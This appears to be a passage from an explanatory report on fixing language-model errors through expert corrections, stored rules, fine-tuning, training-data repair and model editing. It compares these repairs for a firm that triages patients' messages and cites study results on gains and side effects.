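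Some questions need information that the table doesn't contain directly, such as which type of drug a trial used. A language model then writes a short program to derive the answer, and the system stores the program for later questions. Roy Choudhury and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by supplying the right answers to 299 questions, and the system wrote 24 programs from them. On 1,201 other questions, F1 rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. For questions about dosing schedules, it rose from 21.0% to 93.1%.

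In a version where the corrections covered only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the programs had learned more than just the corrected answers.

But for questions about one class of cancer drugs, anti-VEGF agents, F1 fell from 100% to 5.9%. Although every correction was right, the system had reused a program it had learned for a related kind of question. There were only 17 anti-VEGF questions, so the drop took roughly 1.3 points off the average, and the overall score still rose by 7. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert has to approve each stored rule. The expert would also need to see what else the rule will apply to.

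### Changing the weights

Further training can correct faults that a better prompt can't. Shbita, Gentile and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging*, wanted one of IBM's small models to write database queries in GraphQL. Its accuracy was about 20%, and improving the prompt raised this only to 27%. Fine-tuning the model (training it further) on 10,000 labelled examples raised accuracy to 50%. When the researchers mixed the same examples into about a million general ones, accuracy reached 60%. They found no loss of ability on other tasks.

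Access to the training data can also reveal the cause of a fault. A similar model often failed to fill gaps in computer code because it got the indentation wrong. Shbita and colleagues traced this to training examples that cut the code at logical boundaries, so the missing parts rarely included any indentation. After they made new examples with cuts at random points, the success rate on single-line gaps rose from 15% to 72%.

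Sometimes a model scores badly because the test is faulty. In another project, several models did badly on the same part of a document question-answering test. Shbita and colleagues compared the results with subject experts' judgements and found faults in the reference answers and the automatic grading. After they corrected these, four models' correctness scores rose from about 0.7 to between 0.83 and 0.90, although the models hadn't changed.

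Training on expert feedback can also help with some categories more than others. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) describes a small language model that picks out sentences about drugs and other evidence. Expert feedback raised its average F1 from 0.602 to 0.684, with the largest gains for rare or vaguely defined categories such as prescription medicines. The model became slightly worse at recognising injection equipment and straws, though this may be noise. Its score for the drug PCP, which the reports hardly ever mention, stayed at zero.

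Model editing tries to avoid retraining by altering a few weights directly, usually to replace one fact with another. Changing a fact should also change whatever follows from it, but when Cohen and others tested this in 2023, editing methods often failed, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli found in 2024 that repeated edits made models gradually forget earlier edits and get worse at other tasks, until their performance collapsed. Both studies used models that are now old, and both tested edits to facts. The refill rule is a habit that affects thousands of different messages, so it is unclear what an editor would change.

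### Choosing a repair

The software firm's choice of repair depends first on what the firm can access. A repair that affects more messages can correct more mistakes but can also cause more.

| Repair | Access needed | Expert's work | What it can affect | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking irrelevant words or features | Weights or training data | Inspecting many explanations | Any message with the marked word or feature | Cases where the word is a useful clue, and possible substitutes |
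| Choosing questions | An API is enough | A few hours in Feng and colleagues' projects | Every label from the small model | The answers as well as the weights, on later data and at other sites |
| Editing the prompt | An API is enough | Minutes per change, but sometimes months in total | Potentially every message | All earlier failures, plus ordinary messages |
| Storing guidelines or rules | An API and retrieval software | Writing and approving each rule | Any message that the software matches to the rule | Each kind of message separately |
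| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a provider's training service | Often thousands of labelled examples | The whole model | Unrelated tasks too |

Some of these times are rough estimates. One practitioner told Lee and Kahng, "For two months, all I did was tweak and tune prompts." Changing a concept score or steering a model while it runs requires access to the model's internals, as fine-tuning usually does.

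If the firm has only API access, it could have the language model answer questions written by a physician about each message, such as whether the patient reports a new symptom, and combine the answers with a simple rule. If the system still marked a breathless patient's message as routine, the firm could see whether the model had answered a question wrongly or the physician had left one out. This would help the firm avoid the vague test results that produced the results-actionability gap.

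A random sample of messages would be a poor test of any of these repairs. If one message in 100 is a refill request from a patient with worrying symptoms, a sample of 200 will contain about two. The firm should collect such cases deliberately and report results on them separately from results on ordinary refill requests, where the repair is most likely to make the model worse.

The physician can also be wrong. In Gourabathina and colleagues' study, individual physicians disagreed with the majority about one time in ten. When a physician mislabels a single message, the harm is usually limited to that message, but a rule based on that label would repeat the mistake for every similar patient. A second physician could review each new rule in far less time than it would take to trace its effects later.
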